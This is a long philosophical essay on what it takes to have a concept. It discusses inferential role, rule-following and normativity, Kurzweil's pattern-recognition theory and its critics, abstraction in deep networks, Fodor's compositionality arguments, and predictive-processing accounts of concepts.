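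Rules of inference are not enough by themselves, as the logician Arthur Prior showed in 1960 with an invented connective, "tonk". One may infer "*p* tonk *q*" from *p*, and *q* from "*p* tonk *q*". Together, these rules allow anyone to infer any statement from any other. Peacocke can exclude "tonk" because he also requires that something make the inferences preserve truth. "And" meets this requirement because "*p* and *q*" is true when both parts are true and false otherwise. "Tonk" can't meet it because, when *p* is true and *q* is false, the first rule requires "*p* tonk *q*" to be true and the second requires it to be false.

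Peacocke's condition for having the concept "red" depends on perception as well as inference. Roughly, the thinker must be disposed to judge that something is red when it looks red to her in normal conditions. She must also be disposed to judge that something she can't see is red when she believes it has the property that makes red things look red. A good colour detector might meet the first half of this condition, but it would need some way of thinking about unseen things to meet the second.

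The main objection to the inferential role view, which philosophers call the problem of holism, is that it makes having a concept depend on everything else one believes. The worker infers that a ripe plum won't keep because she believes that soft fruit rots. A colleague who expects to freeze the plums doesn't infer this. If every inference contributes to the content of "ripe", the two have different concepts of ripeness, and they aren't disagreeing when one calls a plum ripe and the other denies it. The worker would also get a new concept each time she learned something about fruit.

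Peacocke avoids this problem by counting only a few inferences as essential to a concept. This works well for "and", where the list is short and seems complete. A list for "ripe" is much harder to produce, and even logical words can be difficult. In 1985 the logician Vann McGee published what he took to be counterexamples to modus ponens, the rule for inferring *q* from *p* and "if *p* then *q*". Nobody supposes that he lost the concept of "if" as a result. A defender of Peacocke could say that McGee still found the inference compelling but overruled it on reflection, as someone can see two lines as unequal while knowing that they are the same length. That may be true of McGee, but it weakens Peacocke's condition, which would no longer require people to accept the inferences that define their concepts.

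Brandom accepts the holism but denies that it prevents communication. The worker and her colleague can understand each other if each can keep track of what the other's words commit her to, even when those commitments differ. Jerry Fodor, the American philosopher who was the leading defender of a language of thought, instead rejected the holism by removing inference from the account. *Review of Concepts* (Stainton and Viger, 2000) summarises his view as the claim that meaning is information. Roughly, a mental item means "ripe" because ripe things reliably cause it, whatever the thinker goes on to infer. This would allow people with different beliefs to share a concept. It also makes a concept's meaning similar to what a good detector has, so Fodor relies on the item's ability to combine with others to distinguish the worker from the plum sorter.

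### Getting it wrong

If someone sends a dyed, unripe plum through the sorter, the gate opens. The engineers call this a mistake because they built the machine to find ripe plums. If they had built it to find dark, soft plums, opening the gate would have been correct. Whether the machine made a mistake therefore seems to depend on what the engineers wanted. When the worker mistakes the dyed plum for a ripe one, she misapplies a concept of her own, and her judgement would be wrong even if nobody had asked her to sort anything.

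The fourth condition is that there must be a standard for a thinker's uses of a concept, by which some of them are mistakes and not just different responses. It is hard to explain why that standard applies to her. One possible answer is that she has a disposition to call ripe plums "ripe", and that she makes a mistake when something interferes with it. In 1982 the philosopher Saul Kripke objected that a disposition determines what someone will do and doesn't imply that she ought to do it. Ginsborg (2011), in *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules*, illustrates the point with salt, which tends to dissolve in water. If a sample doesn't dissolve because the water is already saturated, we don't say that it has failed to do what it should.

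Hannah Ginsborg's account takes up Kant's idea that concepts are rules. It is hard to see how a child could start by following a rule, since she would need to understand it first. Ginsborg imagines a child who hasn't yet mastered the word "green" but follows an adult's example and puts green objects into a box. The child may feel that a green spoon belongs in the box and a blue one doesn't, even though she can't be thinking "put the green things in here", because she doesn't yet have the concept of green. Similarly, a child who has learned to count by twos may insist that 42 comes after 40 without being able to say that she is adding two. In what Ginsborg calls "primitive normativity", the child takes her response to be appropriate to what came before, without appealing to a rule.

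Training and natural tendencies explain why the child picks the green spoon, just as they would explain a trained animal's choice. According to Ginsborg, the child, unlike the animal, also takes her choice to fit. Ginsborg admits that she can't conclusively rule out the alternatives: that the child merely enjoys an adult's approval, or that she already grasps a rule she can't express. But she thinks neither alternative explains how sorting could help a child acquire a concept. A child who grasps the rule from the start has nothing left to acquire, and if she only gets better at responding, it is unclear why that would ever lead her to see what green things have in common.

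*Rule-Following, Meaning, and Primitive Normativity* (2019) criticises this account for denying that a speaker's understanding of a word guides her use of it. In Ginsborg's examples, the child's dispositions settle her choice of the green spoon, and her sense of what fits accompanies that choice without causing it. Ginsborg can point out that this sense affects the child's behaviour in other ways, for instance by making her protest when she is told to say 43. But this probably won't satisfy a reader who wants to know how having a concept leads people to apply it correctly.

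Castellano (2018), in *Concepts: Neither Representations nor Abilities but Rules*, objects that the children in Ginsborg's example could not claim that 42 is "right" or "fits" without understanding some such word, which would itself require grasping a rule. If grasping that rule consists in finding certain uses of "right" to be right, the explanation never ends. Castellano agrees with Ginsborg that having a concept takes more than a disposition to sort, but he thinks the only addition needed is a disposition to correct one's own mistakes.

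On Castellano's account, someone who has the concept of red is disposed to sort red things from others. In misleading conditions she may sort a blue thing as red, but when she looks more carefully, she moves it to where she has regularly put blue things. She must make the correction spontaneously, which for Castellano means that the surroundings don't display the answer and that she hasn't simply been rewarded for making the correction. Because she has to put the blue thing somewhere, nobody can have the concept of red without some other colour concepts. Castellano cites studies of children between about eighteen months and three years, who can match and categorise colours long before they name them correctly. At some point they begin to move objects from the wrong boxes to the right ones, including objects that other people have misplaced.

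Experimenters can look for spontaneous self-correction. A pigeon that pecks at a picture of celery as if it were a tree, then looks again and stops before it has learned whether food is coming, would come closer to meeting the condition than one that only makes fewer mistakes. However, engineers could give the plum sorter a slower second camera and let it reverse the gate when the two readings disagree. The machine would then correct itself without outside help. Castellano could say that this correction isn't spontaneous because the engineers installed it, but toddlers presumably got their tendency to correct themselves from evolution and upbringing, and it isn't obvious why the source should matter.

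A second look can also introduce an error. The worker may correctly judge that a plum is ripe, then stare at it for another minute and change her mind. Castellano answers that a correction returns her to the way she has regularly responded to things of the same type. But her past responses will fit more than one way of grouping things into types, and the argument from indeterminate content starts from this problem. His account explains how a creature without language could treat one of its own responses as something to undo, but it explains less well why undoing it would be correct.

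### Whether belief needs concepts

Many philosophers think that a creature can't believe anything without concepts. If they are right, stricter conditions for having a concept could rule out beliefs in more creatures. Donald Davidson went further in "Rational Animals" (1982). He argued that a creature has beliefs only if it has the concept of belief, since it must understand that what it believes could be false, and he thought that only creatures with language could understand this. His example, from Norman Malcolm, is a dog that chases a cat towards an oak. The cat swerves and climbs a maple, and the dog barks up the oak. We naturally say that the dog believes the cat is in the oak. Davidson asks whether, if the oak is also the oldest tree in sight, the dog believes that the cat is in the oldest tree in sight. He doubts that anything about the dog could settle the question.

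If Davidson is right, the dog has no beliefs, and neither does an infant who looks longer when a ball changes colour. Psychologists would have to explain the behaviour of both without appealing to beliefs. On Camp's graded view, the dog could have a few representations that it can recombine and use when the cat is out of sight. It could then believe something about where the cat is, even if no English sentence expresses exactly what it believes.

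## Arguments that a pattern recogniser cannot be a concept

In *How to Create a Mind* (2012), the inventor Ray Kurzweil claims that human thought consists of pattern recognition, a view he calls the "pattern recognition theory of mind". Two philosophers who reviewed the book each objected that recognisers alone could never produce thought. Two more objections come from older debates about where concepts come from and how they combine. If any of these four objections is right, the boldest reductionists are wrong, but a careful reductionist may be able to accept some of them.

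### Kurzweil's theory

According to Kurzweil, the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, contains about 300 million pattern recognisers. Each is a small group of neurons that fires in response to a particular pattern, and the recognisers are arranged in layers. The philosopher Edward Feser gives a simplified example in his First Things article *Kurzweil's Phantasms*. One recogniser fires at a vertical line and another at a loop, and together they trigger a recogniser for the letter P. This recogniser and those for E, A and R then trigger one for the word "PEAR".

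Signals also travel downwards. Berfrois' *Mind Out*, an extract from a review by the philosopher Colin McGinn, explains that a shape is more likely to count as an "E" if it comes after "APPL". According to the theory, this is because the "E" recogniser then fires at a lower threshold. To use invented figures, suppose it normally fires when a shape matches an E by at least 80%, but after "APPL" it fires at 50%. A smudged letter that matches by 60% will then count as an E after "APPL" but not on its own.

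Kurzweil (2013) thinks the same process continues far above the level of words. In *How to Make a Mind*, he writes that mammals can represent an arrangement of elements with a symbol, then use that symbol as an element in a larger arrangement. In humans, he says, these arrangements have become complex enough for us to call them ideas. Unlike the plum sorter, one of his recognisers can contribute to many larger patterns, a little as one concept contributes to many thoughts. The recogniser for P, for example, contributes to "PEAR", "PLUM" and "APPLE".

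The layered recognisers Kurzweil described in 2012 resemble models of vision that researchers had been building since at least 1980. The networks that now classify images also have layers that respond to progressively larger patterns. Objections to Kurzweil's recognisers therefore tend to apply to both the earlier models and these networks.

### Universality and determinacy

Feser draws on a distinction that Aristotle and Aquinas made between concepts and "phantasms", which are representations of things one can perceive, such as a mental image of a triangle. He argues that Kurzweil's recognisers are at best phantasms:

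1. The concept of a triangle applies to every triangle without exception, and it is definitely about triangles and nothing else.
2. An image or recogniser has only limited generality, and nothing in it settles what it represents.
3. Therefore no image or recogniser is the concept of a triangle.

The claim about generality is convincing for images. A triangle that someone pictures must have three equal sides, two or none, so it always has a feature that some other triangles lack. Feser extends the claim to recognisers, but a recogniser doesn't have to resemble what it recognises. A program that counts the straight sides of closed figures can respond to all three kinds of triangle. It would still miss a triangle whose sides were a light year long. A person could never see that triangle as a whole either, but she can think about it, so her thought seems to be more general than her eyesight.

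Even a picture can be general, depending on how someone uses it. George Berkeley, whom Feser accuses of confusing concepts with images, pointed out that a proof about one drawn triangle can hold for all triangles. If the drawn triangle has two equal sides but the proof does not depend on their being equal, the proof also holds for triangles without equal sides. A careful reductionist could likewise say that a recogniser becomes fully general through the inferences it contributes to. This reply is not available to the boldest reductionist, who appeals only to the recogniser.

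The claim about determinacy is harder to answer. Feser argues that a picture of a black isosceles triangle could represent triangles, black triangles, isosceles triangles or a dunce's cap. Writing "triangle" underneath wouldn't help, because the label could refer to this triangle, to all triangles or to the word itself. Similarly, the "PEAR" recogniser might represent pears, the word "pear" or any set of marks that looks like that word. Feser argues that examining what causes the recogniser to fire and what it affects wouldn't settle the question, because those processes can also be interpreted in more than one way.

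Knowing what makes the recogniser fire helps to some extent to show what it represents. If it fires at the printed word and never at the fruit, it probably doesn't represent the fruit. But Feser is right that the causes will never rule out every alternative. That leaves the question of whether the meaning of people's thoughts is any more determinate.

Saul Kripke's 1982 reading of Wittgenstein suggests that a person's concepts may be as indeterminate as a pattern recogniser's. Suppose that someone has never added numbers as large as 57. Kripke defines an operation called "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Every answer she has ever given fits quus as well as it fits addition. If we ask her for 68 plus 57, she will say 125, but quus gives 5, and her past answers do not settle which is correct by the standard she was using. She may remember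 telling herself to count the two groups together, but she could have meant "count" in an equally odd way. If this kind of indeterminacy shows that a recogniser has no concepts, it seems to show that she has none either.

Feser accepts that the problem applies to brains. He concludes that abstract thought isn't a wholly material process, since people clearly have thoughts with definite contents. In his First Things review he says that materialists who deny that people have such thoughts hold a position "of dubious coherence at best", presumably because a denial must itself mean something definite. His argument also assumes that something immaterial could settle what a thought is about when nothing physical can. Kripke considered a similar suggestion, that meaning addition by "plus" is a special state unlike any other, and objected that it remains mysterious how a state of a finite mind could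 determine the answers to infinitely many sums. Calling the state immaterial doesn't make this less mysterious.

A second reply is that exact content may be unnecessary. Feser (2013), in *Da Ya Think I'm Sphexy?*, discusses Daniel Dennett's view that a physical system responds only to the form of its signals, but that a complicated enough system can approximate one that responds to their meaning. Feser answers that children use ketchup as blood at Halloween, but adding more ketchup never produces even imperfect blood. The comparison holds if meaning is a separate ingredient that physical systems lack. If meaning instead depends on how a system uses its signals, more complicated use could come closer to it, as polygons with more sides come closer to a circle. Feser's argument doesn't show which view of meaning is right, so it gives people who don't already share his view little reason to deny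 that a recogniser can be a concept.

### Thinking with nothing to recognise

McGinn's review of Kurzweil, "Homunculism" (2013), makes a simpler objection. McGinn says that pattern recognition belongs to perception and that most of the mind does something else. His examples include imagining, reasoning, intending, calculating, talking silently to oneself, moods and itches. Itches and moods are a problem for a theory of the whole mind, but someone could have an itch without any concepts. The other examples support an argument about concepts:

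1. To recognise something is to respond to it when it is present.
2. People often think about things when nothing prompts them by being present.
3. Therefore much thinking is not recognition, and the concepts people use in it are more than recognisers.

The requirement of stimulus independence also serves as an objection, since someone can work out 17 times 6 in bed at night without looking at 102 objects. Kurzweil can reply that his recognisers don't need a stimulus to fire. He thinks that people remember things with the same patterns they used to perceive them, and that the brain constantly predicts what it will experience next. If other recognisers can make a recogniser fire, it could play a part in thought even when the person's eyes are closed.

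Du Castel (2015) makes this reply more exact in *Pattern activation/recognition theory of mind*, which adds pattern activation to Kurzweil's theory. He writes patterns as grammars, which are sets of rules for replacing symbols with other symbols. For example, a rule might replace A with B, C and D. If B, C and D stand for "draw a square", "draw a circle" and "draw a triangle", the grammar produces the three shapes. If they stand for "spot a square" and so on, the same grammar recognises the shapes. A grammar can also do both. One of du Castel's examples draws a square each time it recognises a circle, and stops when there are no more circles.

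If the same structure can both recognise and produce a pattern, the argument's first premise no longer rules out much. The mechanism that recognises pears could also produce an image of a pear when none is present. But having an image of a pear is different from thinking something about pears. The same image could accompany the thought that there is a pear in the kitchen, that there isn't one, or that it would be nice to have one. Activating the recogniser doesn't distinguish between these thoughts, so something else has to supply the "not" or the wish and keep it connected to the pear.

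In his plans for an artificial brain, Kurzweil would add a module that continually searches the system's patterns for inconsistencies, and another that looks in unrelated fields for solutions to open questions. He would also let the system step through several lists at once, for "structured thought". A list might contain the conditions a solution has to satisfy, and each step could start a search through the system's existing ideas. Working through a list is not obviously recognising anything, so this addition seems to concede part of McGinn's point.

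Du Castel prefers to do without separate modules. He treats checking and organising as "patterns of patterns", which grammars can express because one grammar can describe another. He also shows that his grammars can compute anything a Turing machine can. That is enough to do arithmetic in the dark, but it makes the theory less informative. If every possible program counts as a pattern, then to claim that thinking is the activation and recognition of patterns is to claim little more than that thinking is computation. A critic of reduction could accept that and still ask which computations give a system concepts.

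McGinn also complains that Kurzweil writes as if neurons could recognise things, and so creates millions of homunculi, or little people inside the head, which explains McGinn's title. The neuroscientist Joe Herbert replied in The New York Review of Books that groups of neurons do recognise things, and that the brain produces the mind as wings enable flight. McGinn answered that wings enable birds to fly, but it is the bird that flies. He also said that signals in a telephone system carry information only because conscious people use it.

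McGinn may be right about how we should use the word "recognise", but this is a weak objection to a reduction of concepts. The reductionist can say that a person recognises pears because her neurons respond in a certain way, and that she has the concept because of how her other abilities use that response. The concept would then belong to the person, even if mechanisms alone explained how she has it.

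### Learning what several things share

Even if recognisers can do the work of concepts once a thinker has them, someone still has to explain where they come from. John Locke thought that people form general ideas by abstraction. Someone sees the same colour in milk, snow and chalk, considers the colour apart from everything else, and lets it stand for everything of that kind. Critics have long suspected that this explanation assumes what it is meant to explain:

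1. A recogniser learns a category by extracting what several examples have in common.
2. Any set of examples has indefinitely many things in common.
3. To extract the right one, the learner must already represent it.
4. Therefore abstraction cannot explain how a learner first comes to represent a category.

Laurence and Margolis (2012), in *Abstraction and the Origin of General Ideas*, test the argument by asking how a learner could represent snowballs before it has any idea of white. If it represents each one as cold, round and white, it already has the idea it is supposed to acquire. If it represents them only as "this", "this" and "this", it has no reason to group them. Even if it did, the group would include only the snowballs it had met, and wouldn't distinguish their whiteness from their coldness or shape.

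A third possibility, which Laurence and Margolis find in the work of the philosopher Thomas Reid, is that the learner represents the particular whiteness of each snowball and then notices that these whitenesses are similar. But "similar" is already a general idea, and it isn't specific enough, because any two things are similar in infinitely many ways. The learner would need the idea of similarity with respect to whiteness, which again includes the idea it was supposed to learn.

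The philosopher Edmund Husserl raised a related problem around 1900 that now serves as an objection to deep image networks. In these networks, small filters scan a picture for simple patterns such as edges. A later step, called pooling, replaces neighbouring responses with a summary, so the network can respond to an edge without tracking its exact position. Cameron Buckner argued in 2018 that pooling supplies the mechanism Locke's theory lacked, because it discards irrelevant differences. AlexNet, the 2012 network that made this method famous, describes each picture with a list of 4,096 numbers. Its designers suggested that the network treats two pictures as similar when their lists are close.

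Husserl objects that everything belongs to many groups of similar things. A red triangle is similar to both a red square and a green triangle. We can distinguish the two groups by saying that members of one share a colour and members of the other share a shape. If the network has only similarities, it can distinguish the groups only by further similarities to earlier pictures, and those similarities need distinguishing in turn. The critics say that however long this continues, the network will represent things only as triangle-like, not as triangles.

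An invented example shows how a learning rule can avoid the circle. A trainer wants a network to output "yes" for red things. The network has a detector for red and a detector for triangles, each with a weight that starts at 0. It adds up the weights of the active detectors and outputs "yes" if the sum is above 0, and "no" otherwise. If "no" was wrong, it adds 1 to the weight of each active detector. If "yes" was wrong, it subtracts 1.

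| Example | Active detectors | Sum | Answer | Weights afterwards (red, triangle) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | Red | 0 | No (wrong) | 1, 0 |
| Red triangle | Red, triangle | 1 | Yes (right) | 1, 0 |
| Green triangle | Triangle | 0 | No (right) | 1, 0 |

The network will now output "yes" for a red circle, which it was not trained on. If the trainer had wanted "yes" for triangles, the same three examples would have produced weights of 0 and 1 after the red square was presented a second time. The trainer's corrections determine whether the network groups the examples by colour or by shape. The network never compares two examples or represents how they are similar, much as waves sort pebbles on a beach by size without representing size.

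An obvious objection is that this network had a detector for red from the start. A deep network starts with much less, just the brightness of each point in three colours, and develops detectors for edges and shapes through the same kind of correction. But it still has to start with something that responds alike to different pictures. This fits Laurence and Margolis's conclusion that some general representations are probably innate. They offer this as the best explanation and don't claim to have proved it. Their positive account, in *Abstraction and the Origin of General Ideas*, describes abstraction as a computation over an innate "quality space" of fine-grained representations. For example, a child might be able to register many particular shades from birth and learn which of them count as white.

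*How Do Ideas Become General* defends abstraction differently. It proposes a psychological process that builds general ideas from representations of particular things, and gives a large role to higher-level influences on perception. If a child's expectations affect what she notices about a snowball, she has some guidance in choosing among its infinitely many features.

The third premise therefore seems false as it stands. A learner must be able to respond to the feature that matters, but it doesn't have to represent that feature in advance, as long as something corrects its errors. The argument also concerns only how learners acquire concepts, so even if it succeeded, a recogniser that an animal had from birth could still be a concept.

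That leaves Husserl's claim that a similarity never amounts to a category. A network can use a threshold to turn a degree of similarity into a definite answer, as the small network does. But a thinker also needs to use "triangle" as the same item in different thoughts, such as the thought that no triangle has four sides, and a threshold doesn't provide that. Jerry Fodor suggested that people learn a rough stereotype of triangles statistically, and that learning it causes a separate mental symbol to become attached to the property of being a triangle. On his view, abstraction helps explain how people get the concept, but the concept isn't the stereotype.

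### Why recognisers don't combine like concepts

Fodor had a further reason for keeping concepts and stereotypes apart. In the 1990s he argued that the ability to recognise things can't be essential to any concept, and he called one of his papers "There Are No Recognitional Concepts – Not Even RED". The argument goes like this:

1. A property is essential to a concept only if it composes, meaning that a concept has the property exactly when the complex concepts containing it have it too.
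2. The ability to recognise instances does not compose.
3. Therefore the ability to recognise instances is not essential to any concept.

Recanati (2002), in *The Fodorian Fallacy*, illustrates the second premise with water tanks. Someone who can recognise water in normal conditions may be unable to recognise a water tank, which might be a steel box with no water visible. If she can recognise one, that ability doesn't come from her ability to recognise water. Yet she can think about water tanks, and the concept of water seems to be part of her thought.

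The most famous example, the pet fish, concerns prototypes. A natural way to combine two prototypes comes from fuzzy logic, in which things can belong to categories by degrees. Under its minimum rule, a thing's degree of membership in "A and B" is the smaller of its degrees of membership in A and in B. The typicality values below are invented, with 1 for a perfect example and 0 for something that isn't an example.

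| Animal | As a pet | As a fish | Minimum rule | As a pet fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trout | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Guppy | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The rule works for the dog and is close for the trout, but it fails badly for the guppy. A guppy isn't a very typical pet, because people think first of cats and dogs, and it isn't a very typical fish, because people think of larger ones that live in rivers or the sea. But it's an excellent example of a pet fish. The rule takes the lower of the two scores, so it can't give a guppy more than 0.3 as a pet fish. Averaging the scores gives only 0.35.

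A more complicated formula might give the right value for the guppy, but it would get other cases wrong. Suppose that a sturgeon in someone's garden pond also scores 0.3 as a pet and 0.4 as a fish, but only 0.5 as a pet fish. Any formula that uses only the first two scores must give the guppy and the sturgeon the same value. People seem to know separately that pet fish are usually small and colourful and live in tanks. Neither the prototype of a pet nor that of a fish contains this information.

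Recognisers have the same difficulty. Suppose one recogniser fires when something scores above 0.5 as a pet, and another fires when something scores above 0.5 as a fish. A system that recognised pet fish only when both fired would miss the guppy, because neither would fire.

Osherson and Smith (1988) and Kamp and Partee (1995) suggested that this problem is less serious than it seems, because prototypes fail to combine only in fairly unusual cases that would be difficult for any theory. Fodor and Ernest Lepore defended the original objection against them in *The red herring and the pet fish* (1996). Fodor also pointed out that many complex concepts have no prototype. For example, there is no typical example of something that isn't a cat, since bricks, Tuesdays and giraffes qualify equally well, but everyone can think that something isn't a cat.

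Typicality is also different from membership. A guppy in someone's tank is definitely a pet and definitely a fish, however untypical it may be of either. If we give it 1 for membership in each category, the minimum rule correctly gives 1 for "pet fish". So the membership conditions for the two categories combine, although the typicality scores do not. A concept is therefore unlikely to be just a prototype, since a prototype leaves out the membership conditions. But recognition may still be essential to some concepts.

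Recanati accepts that recognitional abilities don't compose, but argues that they can still be essential to some concepts. Fodor worries that someone could think of red apples without being able to think of red, if having the concept of a red apple didn't require everything that having the concept of red requires. Recanati answers that this can't happen if the concept of red is part of the concept of a red apple. Suppose having the concept of red requires being able to recognise red things. Anyone who has the concept of a red apple must have the concept of red, so she must be able to recognise red things, but she doesn't need a separate ability to recognise red apples.

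Recanati calls this simple inheritance. Fodor's first premise requires compositional inheritance, in which the complex concept has its own recognitional ability that depends on those of its parts. Reference works this way, since what "red apple" refers to depends on what "red" and "apple" refer to, but Recanati sees no reason why everything essential to a concept should. Simple inheritance is enough to explain why people who can think of red apples can also think of red, which was Fodor's reason for having a requirement. This answers a defender of Fodor who objects that Recanati weakened the requirement only to escape the conclusion.

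On this reply, a concept may include a recogniser without being one. A person who couldn't recognise water might lack the ordinary concept of water, even though recognising water doesn't explain how she combines that concept with the concept of a tank. *The notion of a recognitional concept and other confusions* (2010) argues that Fodor's attacks rest on fallacies, but also that philosophers should stop talking about recognitional concepts, because the idea was never a sensible theory of concepts. It separates that idea from the more traditional view that concepts have their basis in perception, so rejecting recognitional concepts doesn't require rejecting the traditional view.

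Some concepts may also require no recognition at all, even concepts of simple qualities. Someone born without colour vision can learn that ripe tomatoes are red, that red and white paint make pink, and that drivers have to stop at red lights. She can believe these things and reason from them, so she seems to have at least some concept of red, though she can't tell red things from green ones by looking. Recanati could say that her concept differs from most people's. But she can combine hers with "apple" or "not" as easily as they can, so the ability to combine concepts doesn't depend on being able to recognise the things they apply to.

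## Concepts as parts of a predictive model

One objection to Kurzweil's recognisers was that they respond to patterns, while people often think when there is nothing to respond to. Predictive processing gives reductionists a richer theory, in which the brain constantly predicts its own sensory input and learns from its errors. The philosophers Andy Clark and Jakob Hohwy, two of its leading defenders, think the same few principles can explain perception, action and thought. If they are right, concepts are parts of a predictive model.

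### Predictions down, errors up

The signals that reach the brain usually have more than one possible cause. A dark patch on a plum could be a bruise, a shadow or ripe skin. The brain can't directly observe which state of the world produced the signal, so it has to infer this hidden cause. According to predictive processing, it does this with a generative model, which contains estimates of hidden causes and predicts the input they would produce.

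The model has several levels. When the packing-house worker picks up a plum, the lowest level might represent the pressure on her thumb. Higher levels might represent the plum's softness, then its ripeness, then the ripeness of the whole crate. Suppose that every plum in the crate has been ripe so far:

1. The estimate for the crate generates a prediction that the next plum will be ripe.
2. The prediction of a ripe plum generates a prediction of its softness, which generates a prediction of the pressure on her thumb.
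3. The plum turns out to be harder than that. The prediction error goes up to the levels for softness and ripeness, and their estimates change.
4. The plum now seems less ripe than the crate estimate predicted, so a further error goes up to the level for the crate.

One hard plum will barely change the estimate for the crate, but twenty will probably change it noticeably. Each level provides evidence for the level above and expectations for the level below. Higher levels track regularities that last longer or cover more space. In the brain, all the levels are supposed to update at once, so describing the process in steps only makes it easier to follow.

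Some errors deserve more weight than others. In the earlier example, a model that predicted a softness of 6 and received a reading of 8 moved its estimate halfway, to 7. This is the right response only if the old estimate and the reading are equally reliable. Researchers measure reliability as precision, which is 1 divided by the variance, so readings that scatter widely have low precision. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the update is

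new estimate = old estimate + [*r* / (*r* + *p*)] × (reading − old estimate)

where *r* is the precision of the reading and *p* is the precision of the old estimate. Suppose *p* is 1 and the probe is a good one, with an *r* of 3. The error of 2 gets a weight of 3/4, and the estimate rises from 6 to 7.5. If the probe is wet and *r* falls to 0.25, the weight is only 1/5 and the estimate rises to 6.4.

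With the good probe, the new estimate has a precision of 4, the sum of the precisions of the old estimate and the reading. If the next reading is also 8, the error is 0.5 and its weight is 3/7, so the estimate rises only to about 7.7. The model becomes harder to change as evidence accumulates. This works well for a plum on a table but badly for anything that changes, so the higher levels also have to estimate how quickly things change and how reliable each kind of evidence is. For example, a model might learn to give less weight to colours in dim light.

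The formula is a special case of Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising the probability of a hypothesis in light of evidence. Brains probably couldn't apply the theorem exactly, because the calculations are often far too slow. According to the theory, a brain that reduces its average error over the long run will approximate the right answers. Williams (2018), in *Predictive coding and thought*, says that support for the theory comes mostly from simulations of artificial neural networks. Some researchers also think that the mechanisms the theory needs, such as plentiful connections from higher to lower areas, match the brain's anatomy well.

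### What a concept would be

Hohwy suggests that perceptions are basically short-term expectations and concepts are longer-term ones. The worker's concept of ripeness would then be the part of her model that represents ripeness as a hidden cause. She uses it to predict how soft a plum will feel now, how sweet it will taste if she bites it, and whether it will be mouldy next week. Evidence about any of these changes what she expects of the others. Engineers could give the plum-sorting machine a small model of the same kind, so on this view the worker differs from it mainly in how many levels and connections her model has.

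This account can explain how people think about absent things. If the precision of the sensory input falls to zero, *r* in the formula is 0 and the input no longer changes the estimates. The model can still generate predictions, and defenders of the theory use this "offline simulation" to explain imagination and planning. The worker could imagine the plums on her tree using the same model that helps her sort plums. This meets part of Camp's requirement of stimulus independence, but to meet the rest, the worker also has to combine what she imagines with other thoughts.

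Prediction errors can also reveal some of the model's mistakes. If the worker bites a dyed plum and it tastes sour, the error lowers her estimate of its ripeness without anyone correcting her. But if she sells the plum instead, she may never receive that error, even though her judgement was wrong. A model can predict all the input it ever receives and still be wrong about the cause. Prediction error therefore helps explain how a thinker discovers a mistake, but not what makes her judgement mistaken.

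### One structure used at different depths

Machery concluded that prototypes, exemplars and theories have too little in common to form one scientific kind. In 2022 the philosopher Christian Michel proposed that all three come from a single structure. On his account, a concept is a prediction unit, a small group of neurons that generates predictions. Activating the unit makes a network of other units available. For example, the unit for dogs connects to units for barking, fur and particular dogs. The weights on the prediction errors determine how much of the network becomes active.

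If someone hears barking in thick fog, visual details are unreliable and get little weight. The general expectation that dogs bark is enough to explain the noise, so she categorises the animal in the way prototype theories describe. If she sees the animal clearly and it looks like a dog she remembers, the details get more weight and the memory of that dog predicts them best, so her behaviour fits exemplar theories.

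Michel explains the use of theories as activity spreading upwards and sideways from a concept's unit. In 1989 the psychologist Lance Rips asked people to imagine a round object three inches across. Most said it was more similar to a quarter but more likely to be a pizza. They knew that a mint makes all its quarters the same size, while a cook can make a pizza as small as she likes. On Michel's account, people judge similarity by comparing features below the units for pizzas and quarters, and judge likelihood by using neighbouring units for dough, cooks and coin-making.

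If Michel is right, Machery's three kinds of knowledge are three ways of using one kind of thing, and psychologists have less reason to drop the notion of a concept. However, the account is flexible enough to fit almost any result. Michel says that what counts as a prototype depends on the task. Someone deciding whether a piece of music is typical of Bach may use a very detailed prototype, while someone remembering that Bach wrote the Brandenburg Concertos needs hardly any detail about that exemplar. Experimenters could still test the account by making details less reliable, for instance by blurring pictures. People should then rely less on memories of particular examples.

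Michel also explains typicality by probability. A sparrow is a more typical bird than an ostrich because the model assigns a higher probability to something being a sparrow, given that it is a bird. These probabilities can't just reflect how often people see different birds, since many people see chickens more often than robins and still think of robins as more typical. The probability of a guppy among pets and among fish also doesn't determine how typical it is as a pet fish.

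A more basic difficulty is that Michel counts every prediction unit as a concept, including many that people can't express or become aware of. Even English speakers' categories for "r" and "l" would then be concepts. *Predictive minds can think* (Rappe, 2022) adopts Michel's general view but suggests that concepts in the traditional sense must also be stable, available to consciousness and useful in several areas of life. Michel's account explains how one concept can organise many kinds of information, but it explains less well how that concept becomes part of a thought, because he leaves open how concepts combine.

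### Categories that start from the body's needs

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and the neuroscientist Earl Miller doubt that animals store categories at all. In *Categorization is ‘baked’ into the brain*, Barrett and Miller (2026) review evidence from anatomy, brain recordings and psychology, and argue that categorisation begins with predictions of what the body will need and which actions will meet that need. This is much earlier than on the traditional view, in which the brain detects an object's features, compares them with a representation in memory, and only then decides what to do.

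The news article by MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences explains the proposal with the example of meeting a dog. Someone walking in an unfamiliar neighbourhood may already have a plan for backing away from danger when a dog appears. On her own street, she may be ready to kneel and greet a neighbour's pet. In each case, the plan affects from the start how her brain processes the dog's shape and barking. Miller says that processing a stimulus takes several hundred milliseconds, so an animal that waited for the result before preparing to act would often be too late. In Quanta Magazine's *A New Framework for How the Brain Compresses Our Noisy World* (2026), a person hears a rhythmic patter as a pigeon taking off when on an open street by day, but as a stranger's footsteps when in a dark alley.

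Barrett and Miller's anatomical evidence comes from the cerebral cortex, where neurons become larger, fewer and better connected from the areas that first receive signals from the eyes, ears and skin to the limbic areas, which help regulate the internal organs. Many small neurons send signals to a few large ones, so the signals are compressed and lose detail. Recordings from single neurons in macaques fit this description, because the signals become more abstract and more relevant to behaviour along the way. Other connections run in the opposite direction and, according to Barrett and Miller, expand the compressed summaries into detailed predictions. These feedback connections may account for as many as 90 per cent of the synapses in the visual cortex.

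This is good evidence that the brain compresses its input and that feedback affects perception. It is weaker evidence that categories begin as plans for action, because the number of connections doesn't show what signals they carry. Some of them could help direct attention or compare the input with a stored prototype, which would fit the traditional view. The evidence would be stronger if experimenters changed only the action an animal was preparing and found that its early sensory areas then grouped the same stimuli differently.

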